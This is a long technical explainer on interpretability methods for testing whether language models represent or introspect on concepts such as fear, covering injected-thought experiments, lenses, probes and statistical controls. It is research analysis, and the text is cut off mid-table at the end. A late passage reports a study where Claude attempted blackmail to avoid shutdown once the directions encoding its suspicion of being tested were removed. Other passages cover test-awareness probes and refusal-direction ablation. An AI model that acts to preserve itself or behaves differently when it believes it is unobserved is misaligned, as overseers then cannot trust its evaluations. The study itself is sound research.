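Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind these reports, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They found a set of features in the later layers, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. An injected vector activates many other features in the layers just after it, and these "evidence carriers" suppress the gates. With enough suppression, the model can answer "Yes".

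To test this, the researchers left the injection in place but reset the gates to the values they have without it. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, and let it name the concept. With the gates reset, it still named the right one in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% without the reset. So the model could often name the concept even when it would usually have denied detecting anything.

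Answering "No" by default reduces false alarms. The base version of Gemma reported detecting an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, so its reports didn't indicate whether a thought was present. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms disappeared only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. This training makes a "yes" credible, but it may also be why many injected thoughts go unreported.

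Macar and colleagues found two ways to get more reports. In the first, they removed the direction in the activations that drives refusals, because they suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests. In the second, they trained a single constant vector and added it to the output of one layer. The paper's abstract gives the improvements in detection as 53% and 75%, but these are percentage points:

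- Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, almost six times the original rate. The model both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%.
- The trained vector raised detection by 74.7 points on concepts that the researchers had left out of its training, with no false alarms. The paper expresses this gain in the same way as the first, so it should also be read as a difference between two rates.

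The gates behaved much the same after the researchers removed the refusal direction. So the model's reluctance to claim inner states and its default "No" seem to be at least partly separate obstacles to a report.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in three smaller models. They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". On average, the models found the right position in 44–66% of trials, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten. One group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers reset the first group to the values it had without an injection, the model tended to answer "none" even if the later heads still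 carried the position.

These success rates are probably higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary test. The components differ from those in Gemma 3 27B, where Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head was critical and attributed most of the detection to MLP blocks. The tasks also differ, so both accounts could be right.

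### What "nothing" means as an answer

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a concept is present or absent, and the model answers "nothing". At the 20% success rate of the Opus models, with no false alarms, a model that has the concept still gives no correct report 80% of the time. If all those failures are denials, the probability that the concept is present falls only from 50% to

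0.8 / (0.8 + 1) = 44%

Removing Gemma's refusal direction makes its denials more informative. The model then misses 36.2% of injections and correctly denies 92.7% of the controls, so the probability that a concept was injected when the model denies it falls to 28%. A denial is still far from proof that no concept was injected.

The middle layers may also contain evidence that contradicts the answer. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which the model denied detecting an injected thought. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, before falling again in the late layers. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", the injection lowered the ratio, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

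If a model answers "nothing", the researcher can change the prompt before accepting that answer. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt.

Fear that a prompt asks a model to think about could be harder for the model to report than an injected concept. An injected vector doesn't fit the rest of the context, and the evidence carriers seem to respond to this kind of disturbance. A representation of fear does fit the context when the prompt asks for it, so a model that can detect injected fear may have no comparable signal for fear that it produced itself. None of these experiments tested this possibility.

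### Telling a report from a guess

When Qwen named the wrong concept in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. This has little effect on the results of a study with 821 concepts, because the guess is rarely correct. If a study injected only "apple", the same guess would always be correct, so correct answers would not show that the model had identified the concept.

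A study that injects only fear has the same problem if fear is the model's usual guess for an emotion. A model that names fear in 30% of its replies whatever the researcher injects would score 30% on fear without any access to its activations. To find the guessing rate, the researcher has to inject other emotions and count how often the model still says "fear". Asking for any emotion in a fresh conversation is a less reliable check, because a model's usual guess can change with the wording of the question. Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, but 2.4% when asked to pick a random one.

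The prompt can also reveal the concept's name. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald had the model say the concept word, such as "Bread", before the question about injected thoughts. This caused no false alarms when there was no injection. With an injection at layer 35, Qwen named the right concept in 23.8% of trials, up from 6.1%. At every layer, detection improved less than naming did. The model apparently detected an anomaly and used the visible word to identify it.

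Other results suggest that detecting a thought and naming it are separate steps. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, detection hardly changed, but the model named the concept much less often, especially after injections in later layers. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without knowing its content, and that continued injection eventually pushes them towards the right word.

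A model's "yes" can also be a guess. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald also found little bias toward "yes" on simple questions, but they found more when the question resembled the one about injected thoughts. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed more often than that to detect a thought injected into itself. But at many other layers, it said just as often that *another* model had received an injection, so a "yes" about itself was weak evidence there.

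Injecting random vectors tests whether any disturbance is enough for a model to detect an injection. Opus 4.1 detected none of Lindsey's random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then it detected 9 out of 100. In the ten-position task, accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues also put the concept words into the text without an injection, and the models rarely identified the words' positions.

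Trials without an injection are essential, but there have to be enough of them. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 10%. A rate that high could explain Qwen's 3.6% detection rate at its worst layer, but not the 53.9% at its best.

Whoever scores the replies should not know which concept to expect. Lederman and Mahowald used a language model as the judge, gave it the injected word and told it to be very lenient. They found it was sometimes too permissive, so in a later experiment they counted exact mentions of the word instead. A blind judge would see only the reply and a shuffled list of possible concepts. The auditors in the secret-keeping study were blind in that they knew what kind of secret to look for but not the secret itself. Zou and colleagues avoided using a judge by reading the model's scores for the eleven permitted answers.

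Researchers can also avoid the naming problem by having the model report through a different task. In a 2026 experiment, researchers told several open models to double the answer to a sum whenever they detected a particular injected emotion. The models had to give the ordinary answer when the researchers injected a different emotion or nothing. A push towards the word "anger" does not directly favour the right number, so a correct answer is harder to explain as an impulse to say the word. After seeing examples in the prompt, the best models did well overall. But Gemma 4 31B did worse with fear and disgust than with anger, joy, sadness and love, so success with one emotion doesn't guarantee success with fear.

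For fear, the main controls would be:

| Trial | Expected reply | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fear vector | Yes, fear | |
| Sadness vector | Yes, sadness | "Fear" is as common as with the fear vector: the model is guessing |
| Random vector of the same length | Mostly no | "Yes" is as common as with the fear vector: any disturbance is enough |
| No injection | No | "Yes" is common: the model claims thoughts by default |
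| No injection, but the prompt mentions fear | No | "Fear" is common: the name comes from the prompt |
| Fear vector, with a question about another model | No | "Yes" is common: the injection favours "yes" |

The copying trial needs a further change because its prompt names the concept. The researcher could tell the model to choose an emotion, think about it while copying the sentence, and name it only afterwards. The model might still make up its answer when asked. To check this, the researcher would compare each answer with a readout from the copied sentence in the same trial and with readouts from other trials. If the answers match the readouts from their own trials no better than those from other trials, they give no evidence of what the model represented while copying.

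## Why the word may not appear, and how to tell the causes apart

Suppose the word list at "ook" contains nothing related to fear, and the model, when asked afterwards, denies having thought about fear. At least six causes could produce this result. They would have different effects at other tokens, in other readouts or after an intervention, so a researcher can often narrow them down.

Before considering any of these causes, the researcher should check that the lens works on the model being studied. The blog post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a Jacobian lens fitted to that small model with 30 sequences of text, then with 150. Even with 150, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers on one of the post's two measures, and the correct answer never ranked higher than 1,756th in the first seven layers. But the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated some of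 the Claude findings on an open-weight model, in a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), so the method can work outside Claude. Researchers can test a lens on a new model with a prompt whose unspoken word is known, such as the one about the animal that spins webs.

### The instruction never produced the concept

Fear reaches "ook" only if an attention head carries it there from the instruction, which the copying task doesn't require.

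In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey suggests how the words "think about" might make this happen. At each token, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every earlier token. A closer match gives the earlier token a higher score, and the head draws on each token in proportion to the exponential of its score. Lindsey proposes that the model estimates how "attention-worthy" a piece of text is and stores the estimate as a direction in the keys. "Think about" would then tag the words that follow as worth attending to, while "don't think about" would give them a weaker tag or one that lowers their scores. If a tag raised the score of "fear" by 2, the head would draw on that token about seven times as much relative to other tokens, since e² ≈ 7.4.

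The proposal would explain why offering a reward works much like a direct instruction, since both could set the same tag. It also fits a replication of the copying experiment on 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Every model represented the concept above baseline when told to think about it, and the gap between the "think" and "don't think" conditions showed no clear trend with model size. The replicators concluded that a simple mechanism was more likely than a model monitoring its own thoughts. But other simple mechanisms would produce the same pattern, and nobody has found the tag or tested whether it has this effect.

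A direct test would take the keys at the word "fear" from a "think" prompt and insert them into a "don't think" prompt, leaving everything else unchanged. If the tags matter, fear should become stronger in the copied sentence. The first heads to examine are the 1% of attention heads in the useful layers that Gurnee and colleagues found best carry J-lens directions from one token to another. Switching off these heads reduced reports of injected thoughts from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce the reports. The researchers did not switch off these heads in the copying task, and they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

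Showing that an instruction had an effect is easier than showing that it had none. A researcher can compare "think about fear" with "think about sadness", which differ in one word, by training a classifier to tell the two apart from activations in the copied sentence and then testing it on new sentences. If the classifier succeeds, some information about the word reached those activations, even if every word list was empty. If it fails, the researcher should inject weak fear and sadness vectors at the same tokens and repeat the test. Unless the classifier succeeds on these trials, its failure on the original ones is little evidence that the instruction had no effect.

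### The model uses the concept without putting it into words

A model can represent something and act on it without producing its name in a word list. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by giving Claude the same short passage after two different questions. One asked for the next word, which Claude could get right only by using some property of the text, such as its tense, and the other asked for the property itself. Because the passage was the same, any difference in the readouts over it had to come from the question.

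In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the Jacobian lens. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and words related to "adjective" appeared at three tokens of the passage. "Past" appeared over a passage in the past tense only when Claude was asked when the events took place. Four more examples, on British spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone, showed the same pattern. When Claude was asked for the next word, the property's name appeared at few tokens or none, yet Claude still continued the British passage with "colour".

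The line-length experiment adds an intervention. Claude read passages whose lines broke at a regular width and did one of three tasks:

| Task | Number words in the readout | Answer | Answer after swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Breaks it at the same place |
| State the line length | At twenty tokens | 46 | 65 |
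| Give the first letter of the line length | At still more tokens | F | S |

In the last task, the model never outputs a number, so the number words in the readout can't just be preparation for saying one. Across eleven passages, the answers to the two questions reliably followed the swap, but the line breaks did not. Claude must have had some information about length to break the lines correctly, but it did not use the number words for that.

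Fear could behave the same way, but the copying task can't show this because the model copies the same sentence whether or not it represents fear. A better task would have the model continue the scene in which a woman stands ten metres from a bear, with either nothing or thick glass between them. If the woman backs away only when there is no glass, the danger is affecting what the model writes. The researcher would then put a question about her feelings before the scene and check whether fear words appear at tokens where they were missing before. Such a question might make emotion words in general more likely to appear, so "fear" should also rank well above "sadness".

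Two experiments give differing hints about how Claude represents emotions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text almost as well as before, so it may not need emotion words internally for that task. However, the researchers kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely outputs, which probably included the answer. They also asked Claude to describe people's experiences, such as waiting by the phone for dreaded news. With the J-lens directions removed, the descriptions were still detailed but read more like a log of events. Claude may therefore need to represent fear in a form close to words for some tasks but not others.

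### Present, but not aligned with the output

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, offers a way to measure how far a concept is from a form the output layer can read. The study uses prompts with a known one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and defines three quantities at each layer:

- A_lin is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the right answer first.
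- A_mlp is the same share after a small trained neural network f has corrected the activation, replacing h with h + f(h).
- The probe gap is A_mlp − A_lin.

When the shares A_mlp and A_lin are both low, Billa treats the concept as not yet represented. When A_mlp is high and A_lin is low, the concept is present but not aligned with the output. When A_lin is high, the concept is aligned, and adding a difference-of-means vector should change the model's output.

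In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens got at most 28% of the geography answers right, while the trained network got 100%. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", the network reached 91% at layer 5, where the logit lens was still at 0%. As predicted, the highest A_lin in a set of prompts tracked how strongly a steering vector could change the answer, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 sets and five models. Adding a "Paris" vector to prompts about London worked at layer 22 of Gemma and did nothing at layer 13. So if a fear vector fails to steer a model at a middle layer, that is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

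The claim that a concept is "present" needs more care, because a trained probe could work out "Thursday" from "Wednesday" by itself. A score of 91% at layer 5 therefore doesn't show that the model had already done so. The paper also states that A_mlp was above 0.7 at layer 15 for all five main sets of prompts, but in its tables the highest values across all layers for two of those sets are 0.65 and 0.63.

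A large gap also doesn't establish that these unaligned concepts are nonlinearly encoded, as Billa describes them. The logit lens reads one fixed set of directions, so it would miss a concept that the model stores linearly in another direction. A tuned lens, which applies only a linear map and a constant, raised the geography score at layer 22 from 26% to 70%. A trained linear classifier was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

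If a probe finds fear but the logit lens shows no word for it, the model may still have a verbal form of the concept, which the Jacobian lens might translate. If the Jacobian lens also finds nothing, the next test is the question about the woman's feelings. Billa gives the gap for five main sets of prompts, which cover arithmetic, geography, sequences, word forms and analogies, so its size for emotions is unknown.

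### The concept fades or something removes it

The representation of fear may be clear in the middle layers and gone by the last one, as the representation of "aquariums" was in Claude Opus 4.1. There are at least two possible explanations besides the obvious one, that the model suppressed the word.

Lindsey suggests that the concept declines because the next word overwhelms everything else once the model is certain of it. The replicators who used open models tested this by recording, for each concept word, the layer where the concept declined and the layer where the model became confident of the next token. The model usually became confident before the concept declined. But across words, the two layers were significantly related in only two models, and only weakly. The position of the decline varied by up to 16 layers between words, while the point of confidence varied by less than 4, so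 confidence can't explain most of the differences between words. It could still contribute to the decline of every concept.

The word may also be missing because new content has displaced it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a list of eight animals followed by eight colours. After the first colour, colour words dominated the readout and most of the animals had disappeared. Within a category, words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, so the animals disappeared because the subject changed, not because time had passed. A sentence about a painting could similarly displace fear that remained in the readout after a frightening scene.

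The lens can't distinguish these explanations. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens can find which variables a model represents, but reveals little about how the model computes them. If "fear" is in the list at layer 20 and missing at layer 28, something changed in between, but the lists don't show what.

The best evidence that a model can actively avoid a word comes from an experiment in which a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France. Claude needed the "France" direction in earlier layers to avoid the word, but not to say it. Gurnee and colleagues modelled the experiment on a method from psychology that treats deliberately avoiding a suggested answer as a sign of conscious processing, because people can give that answer unconsciously. They used only items on which Claude gave the implied answer with a probability of at most 0.15 when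 asked to avoid it. Failures were therefore rare to begin with, and almost any disturbance could have increased them. Removing another country's direction is an important control for this, and it had a much smaller effect than removing the one for France.

Claude could still name France without that direction, so later layers must be able to recover "France" from another representation, perhaps the much larger part outside the J-space. A concept missing from the word lists at 45% of the depth can therefore still reach the output.

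Here the model suppressed a mention in a task that explicitly required this. Nobody has shown that the same process makes an unneeded concept fade while a model copies a sentence, a task where the word is unlikely to appear in the output anyway.

### Other words carry it

If a model represents fear through words such as "danger", "dark" or "terror", a search for "fear" alone will miss it. For example, the words that Sofroniew and colleagues' "afraid" direction promoted most included "panic" and "terror". The researcher can run the same check on a new model by multiplying its fear vector by J and then by W_U, and then search for the highest-scoring words. If the scores are spread thinly across the vocabulary, a word list is unlikely to reveal that vector.

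Gurnee and colleagues tracked the words "danger", "unsafe", "warning" and "toxic" to test whether Claude reacts to danger while reading a message. In ten prompts, the user innocently described something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. At least one of the words typically ranked at or near the top before the user's message had ended. "Fear" was not on their list, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have appeared too.

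They also devised a score that could be adapted to fear. To measure whether Claude suspected a test, they took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the Jacobian lens, subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words, and averaged the result across the useful layers. They compared the scores with descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder at the same positions. A position that the autoencoder method had flagged scored higher than an unflagged one 85% of the time. For fear, the formula would be

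fear score = mean log-probability of fear words − mean log-probability of control words

The researcher should choose both sets before looking at the results. Averaging keeps one word that scores high by chance from deciding the outcome, but it can also hide a concept that the model expresses through a single word, so the individual scores are worth keeping.

A high score for "danger" leaves open whether the model represents fear. Danger is a property of a situation, and fear is someone's reaction to it, so two scenes can separate them:

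- A woman is asleep in her tent. A bear is walking towards her. (danger without fear)
- A woman hears her own dog outside the tent. She is certain it is a bear. (fear without danger)

If "danger" and "dark" rise only in the first scene, they describe the situation. If they also rise in the second, they may represent what the woman feels, though the word "bear" could produce the same effect. A version in which she recognises the dog but mentions seeing a bear on television would control for the effect of the word.

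### The researcher read the wrong tokens or layers

A model may represent a concept at a token that researchers don't check. When Gurnee and colleagues started Claude's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, the most likely next word was "elephant", although they had injected nothing. They found "elephant" in the readout much earlier, at the comma after "If so" in the user's message. When they injected "lightning" into the user's message, Claude reported lightning at the appropriate point in its reply and did not write the word before then. A search limited to the reply could have missed where the answer came from.

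In seven other prompts, the user told Claude to think of an item and not reveal it yet. Claude's eventual choice was typically at or near the top of the list while it was still reading this instruction. In the corresponding base model, such content usually appeared only after the assistant's turn had begun. The best place to look can therefore change with training.

For the sentence about the painting, it makes sense to read the full stop as well as "The" and "on the". At most tokens, the phrases from the oracle lens resembled the upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they more often commented on the situation. At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from the same point, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". In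 Gemma, by contrast, the concept was strongest where its name could have come next.

Reading every token at every layer leaves no position unchecked, but it also makes "fear" more likely to appear by chance. The same search should therefore include control words, and "fear" should count as present only if it appears more often than they do.

A full search of the copied sentence can miss fear if the model retrieves it from the instruction only when it has to answer. The researcher can test for this by asking about the emotion after the copying and blocking attention from the answer to different parts of the text. If the model still names fear when the answer can't attend to the copied sentence, but fails when it can't attend to the instruction, then the model didn't need to carry fear through the sentence. Later tokens can relay information from the instruction, so the researcher has to block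 those routes too.

### Training taught the model not to name it

Training can make a model avoid a word, or avoid claiming an internal state, while leaving the concept intact. The Gemma models trained to play Taboo seemed to have lost easy access to the English word "gold" but revealed it more readily in another language. Separately, Zou and colleagues and Macar and colleagues both found components that can block a model's report of an internal state even when later components carry the relevant information.

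Post-training doesn't simply remove emotional content from the activations. Gurnee and colleagues wrote nine messages in which a user mentioned a death in passing while asking for practical help, and tracked the words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". These words ranked at the top in both the base and post-trained models during the reply, but ranked high mainly in the post-trained model during the user's message.

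A post-trained model can also hold an objection it doesn't state. The researchers had Claude choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the option it had been given.

In both experiments the readout showed what the output didn't, but another experiment suggests that training can change the readout too, so it might explain an empty word list as well as a missing report. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. Afterwards, "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readout during the tasks even without an interruption. Removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement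 in behaviour from the training. If training a model to talk about honesty can add such words to its activations, training it to deny emotions might remove some, though the experiment did not test that.

A researcher can compare a base model with its post-trained version on the same copying prompts, fitting a lens and a fear vector separately to each. If fear is weaker in the post-trained model's word lists but equally strong on other measures, training has probably changed how the model represents fear in words. If fear is equally strong on every measure but the model doesn't report it, the researcher can ask in another language or remove the refusal direction. Both methods also need to be tested on prompts without fear, because removing the refusal direction also increased false alarms.

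### What each cause predicts for fear

The table assumes that every instrument has already detected fear in a case where fear was known to be present. Its predictions follow from the mechanisms above, and nobody has yet run the full set of tests on fear.

| Cause | Word list (logit or Jacobian lens) | Fear vector, probe or sparse latents | Text decoder | Asking the model | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
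| The instruction had no effect | No more fear words than with "mention only" | No higher than with "mention only" | Describes the copying task | May say "fear" because the prompt does | A classifier can't tell "fear" from "sadness" trials, but can when the researcher injects weak vectors |
| The model uses fear without a verbal form | No fear words until a question asks for the feeling | Raised, if trained on scenes rather than names | May describe a threat | Can name fear | The continuation responds to the danger before any fear words appear, and the question brings them in |
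| Fear fades or something removes it | Fear words in the middle layers only | Raised in the middle, at baseline by the end | Mentions fear if it reads a middle layer | Either answer | Resetting the suspected component makes fear return |
| Other words carry it | "Danger", "dark" or "terror" | Depends on what the researcher subtracted | Describes danger or alarm | May name a related feeling | Scenes with danger but no fear, and fear but no danger |
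| The researcher read the wrong place | Fear words elsewhere | Raised elsewhere | Mentions fear elsewhere | Can often name fear | A search of all tokens and layers, then blocking attention to each part of the text |
| Training prevents the name or the claim | Fear words present, or weaker than in the base model | Raised | Mentions fear | Denies it | Comparison with the base model, another language, or removal of the refusal direction |

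Several causes can operate at once. A model might represent fear mainly as "danger", with that representation located at the full stop, and also output a denial when asked about fear.

No current test can fully distinguish an instruction that had no effect from one that produced a representation none of the instruments can read. A classifier can detect only the patterns it is able to learn, so if one kind fails, another might still succeed. The causes also overlap when fear is represented only at the instruction's tokens. One researcher could say that the model never thought about fear while copying, and another that it kept fear available at a token nobody probed. Blocking attention can show where the information is, but not which description of "thinking about fear" is right.

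Fading is also hard to distinguish from active removal, because both produce the same pattern across the layers. To call fear "suppressed", a researcher needs an intervention that brings it back. The researcher first finds a component that weakens the representation of fear, such as a group of attention heads or a direction in an earlier layer. They then reset that component to its value on a neutral prompt and check whether fear becomes stronger in later layers, or whether the model becomes more likely to name it when the task allows.

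Gurnee and colleagues found a similar effect with behaviour instead of a concept. In a test scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it never did so in 180 trials. The researchers then removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which reflected Claude's suspicion that the scenario was a test. Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of the next 180 trials. The suspicion had therefore helped to prevent blackmail, although Claude still didn't attempt it in most trials without that suspicion.

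In the fear example, the same reset should also be run on a prompt that never involved fear. If fear rises there too, the intervention may be creating rather than releasing it. Resetting other components of similar size in the same layers would show whether any disturbance has that effect.

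## Telling a weak representation from noise in small models and small samples

Many of the tests for fear depend on whether a score is "raised". Suppose a researcher tells a small open model to think about fear while it copies the sentence about the painting, and the activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.03 with the model's fear vector. To interpret that score, the researcher has to compare it with the scores the same procedure produces when there is no fear to find.

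### What chance produces

Two directions picked at random are rarely exactly perpendicular. The squared cosines between one direction and each of d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the average square is 1/d and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. In a model with 1,024 numbers per activation, a typical cosine is 0.031, so a fear score of 0.03 would be unremarkable. In Gemma 2 27B, which has 4,608 numbers per activation, a typical cosine is 0.015, and the same score would be about two standard deviations above zero.

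Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and concept vectors tend to share those directions. If nearly all the variation lay along 50 directions, cosines arising by chance would have a spread of about 1/√50, or 0.14, even in a model with thousands of numbers per activation. A researcher who relied on 1/√d, the spread for random directions in d dimensions, would then report many concepts that aren't there.

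The researcher therefore has to get the baseline from the model itself, by building vectors for unrelated concepts, such as "umbrella" and "kaleidoscope", with the same method as the fear vector and scoring the same activations against them. The middle 95% of those scores is the typical range for an irrelevant concept. As in the Gemma 3 27B experiment, a score inside that range could still reflect a real effect of the instruction, but it can't show by itself that fear is present.

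### Fifteen thousand chances to find fear

A search through word lists gives chance many more opportunities than a single average does. Suppose the researcher looks for 30 fear words at 20 tokens and 25 layers, and counts a hit whenever one of the words is in the top ten:

30 × 20 × 25 = 15,000 looks

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens in random order, each look would succeed with probability 10 in 150,000, or 1 in 15,000. On average, the search would find one hit in pure noise. If the looks were independent, 63% of such searches would find at least one.

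The looks are not independent, because neighbouring layers produce similar lists and "afraid" tends to rise when "scared" does. If chance hits came in clumps of five, the average would still be one per search, but only about 18% of searches would contain any. The lists aren't in random order either. Some words appear in many of them for no apparent reason, and if "dark" is one of them, the false-alarm rate could be far above 63%.

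In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result using BERT, a 2018 language model, with random weights. The paper compares the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each review was positive. Several combinations of layer and direction passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, although the network was untrained.

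The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of looks, which here gives 0.05/15,000, or about 1 in 300,000. If the order were random, a given word would top a given list with a probability of 1 in 150,000, so even "fear" in first place would fail the test. The correction is this strict because it doesn't account for overlap between looks. It also requires a probability for each look, which we have only by assuming random order.

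### Shuffling the concepts

A permutation test avoids both problems by applying the same search to mismatched instructions and words. The researcher runs the copying task with several concepts and searches every run for every concept's words. In this invented example, each cell is the number of hits in a full search:

| Instruction | Fear words | Bread words | Mirror words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think about fear | 5 | 8 | 3 |
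| Think about bread | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Think about mirrors | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The matching cells add up to 5 + 11 + 6 = 22. The five other one-to-one pairings of instructions with sets of words have totals of 13, 14, 16, 16 and 17. The true pairing has the highest total of the six, so p is 1/6. With five concepts, there would be 120 pairings and p could be as low as 0.008.

Bread words appear more often than fear words even when the prompt says to think about fear, so comparing the words within that one prompt would wrongly suggest that fear was absent. Shuffling avoids this error because each set of words counts exactly once in every total. It also accounts for the 15,000 checks, because the mismatched pairings were checked just as many times.

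This test shows whether the instruction works for concepts in general. For fear alone, the researcher keeps the fear words and compares the number of hits across prompts. Fear words appear five times under "think about fear" and two or three times under the other instructions, so fear comes first of three, and p is 1/3. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formula for a larger set of comparisons:

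p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of comparisons and b is how many of them score at least as high as the real result. With 20 other concepts, p can't fall below 0.048, and with 100 it can reach 0.0099. The other concepts have to be unrelated to fear, so "ghosts" and "darkness" are unsuitable here too.

Any choice the researcher makes after seeing the results should be repeated for each shuffled version of the data. The most common such choice is to report the layer with the highest score. If the real score is the best of 25 layers, each shuffled score should also be the best of 25 layers.

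The best layer to probe is also hard to identify. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes that other researchers had built to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. When Noël redrew the sample of test items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network's depth, and in the worst case 83%, because the highest-scoring layers had almost equal scores. A claim that fear peaks at layer 20 needs the same check, which is to redraw the test items and see how far the peak moves.

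### The copying experiment in 14 open models

The replication of Lindsey's copying experiment on 14 open models ran into several of these problems. The models, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, had 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The replicators used Lindsey's 50 words, 50 sentences and method for computing concept vectors. They inserted the copied sentence themselves (prefilling) so that the text was identical in every condition. Their baseline was the 95% range of scores for unrelated concept vectors.

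The Gemma results were very noisy without a correction, because a few of the numbers in those models' activations are far larger than the rest and dominated the cosines. The replicators averaged the activations over 50 prompts that only asked the model to copy a sentence, then subtracted this average from every activation before scoring it. The other model families didn't need this step.

When told to think about the concept, every model represented it above the baseline. When told not to think about it, the score was close to the baseline, though often slightly positive. The gap between the scores under the two instructions generally opened in the second half of the layers, as it had in Claude. It was somewhat smaller when the prompt offered a reward or threatened a punishment, and much smaller when the prompt only mentioned the word in a positive or negative statement.

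Raw gaps are not comparable between models, since the same cosine can be large in one and trivial in another. The replicators therefore divided each word's gap by how much it varied between sentences:

normalised gap = average gap over 50 sentences / standard deviation of the gap over those sentences

They took each word's gap at the layer where it peaked, then averaged these peak gaps over the 50 words. They searched the same 19 relative depths in every model, the number available in the shallowest, so that deeper models would not have more chances at a high peak. The gap showed no clear trend with model size in either the Qwen or the Gemma family. In the Tulu models, a stage of preference training narrowed the gap at both sizes tested.

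The replicators acknowledge that with only a few models per family, they could have missed a moderate trend. Choosing the peak layer may also have hidden part of one, because it inflates weak effects more than strong ones. If small models had weaker effects, this would make them look more like the large ones. Even for a word with no real gap, the average over 50 sentences would vary by 1/√50, or 0.14, in these units, and the highest of 19 independent values of that kind is about 0.26 on average. The true figure is probably lower because neighbouring layers are similar. Repeating the calculation with the "think" and "don't think" labels shuffled would show how much of each gap comes from the choice of layer.

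Size may matter more for whether a representation is silent, meaning that it fades to baseline by the final layer. Silent representations were clearest in the two largest Qwen models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters. Some smaller models had a similar but shallower drop, and the Tulu models had none. Fading also depended on the word. In the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the representation of "mirrors" faded but that of "denim" did not, so testing a single word such as "fear" can't show whether a model's representations generally fade.

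### Does the representation grow with the model?

Published results on model size seem to disagree. Lindsey found a larger gap in older and less capable Claude models, while the replication found no clear trend. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the word a model was told to focus on tends to appear in more trials when the Claude model is larger. Differences between the measures could account for much of the disagreement.

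The most important difference may be what each study subtracts. The open-model study subtracts the score under "don't think about mirrors" from the score under "think about mirrors". Both prompts contain the word, so the effect of merely mentioning it largely cancels out. Gurnee and colleagues report the hit rate under the instruction to focus, next to a baseline that doesn't mention the concept. A bare mention already produced hits on most trials, so the rate might rise with model size just because larger Claude models carry words from the prompt further, even if they have no more control over what they represent.

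The two instruments also measure mostly different parts of a concept. Only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance lies in the J-space, the part that word lists can read. Suppose that an activation contains both parts of the "mirrors" vector at strength 1, and that a larger model doubles the readable part:

| | Readable part (6.5%) | The rest (93.5%) | Score on the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
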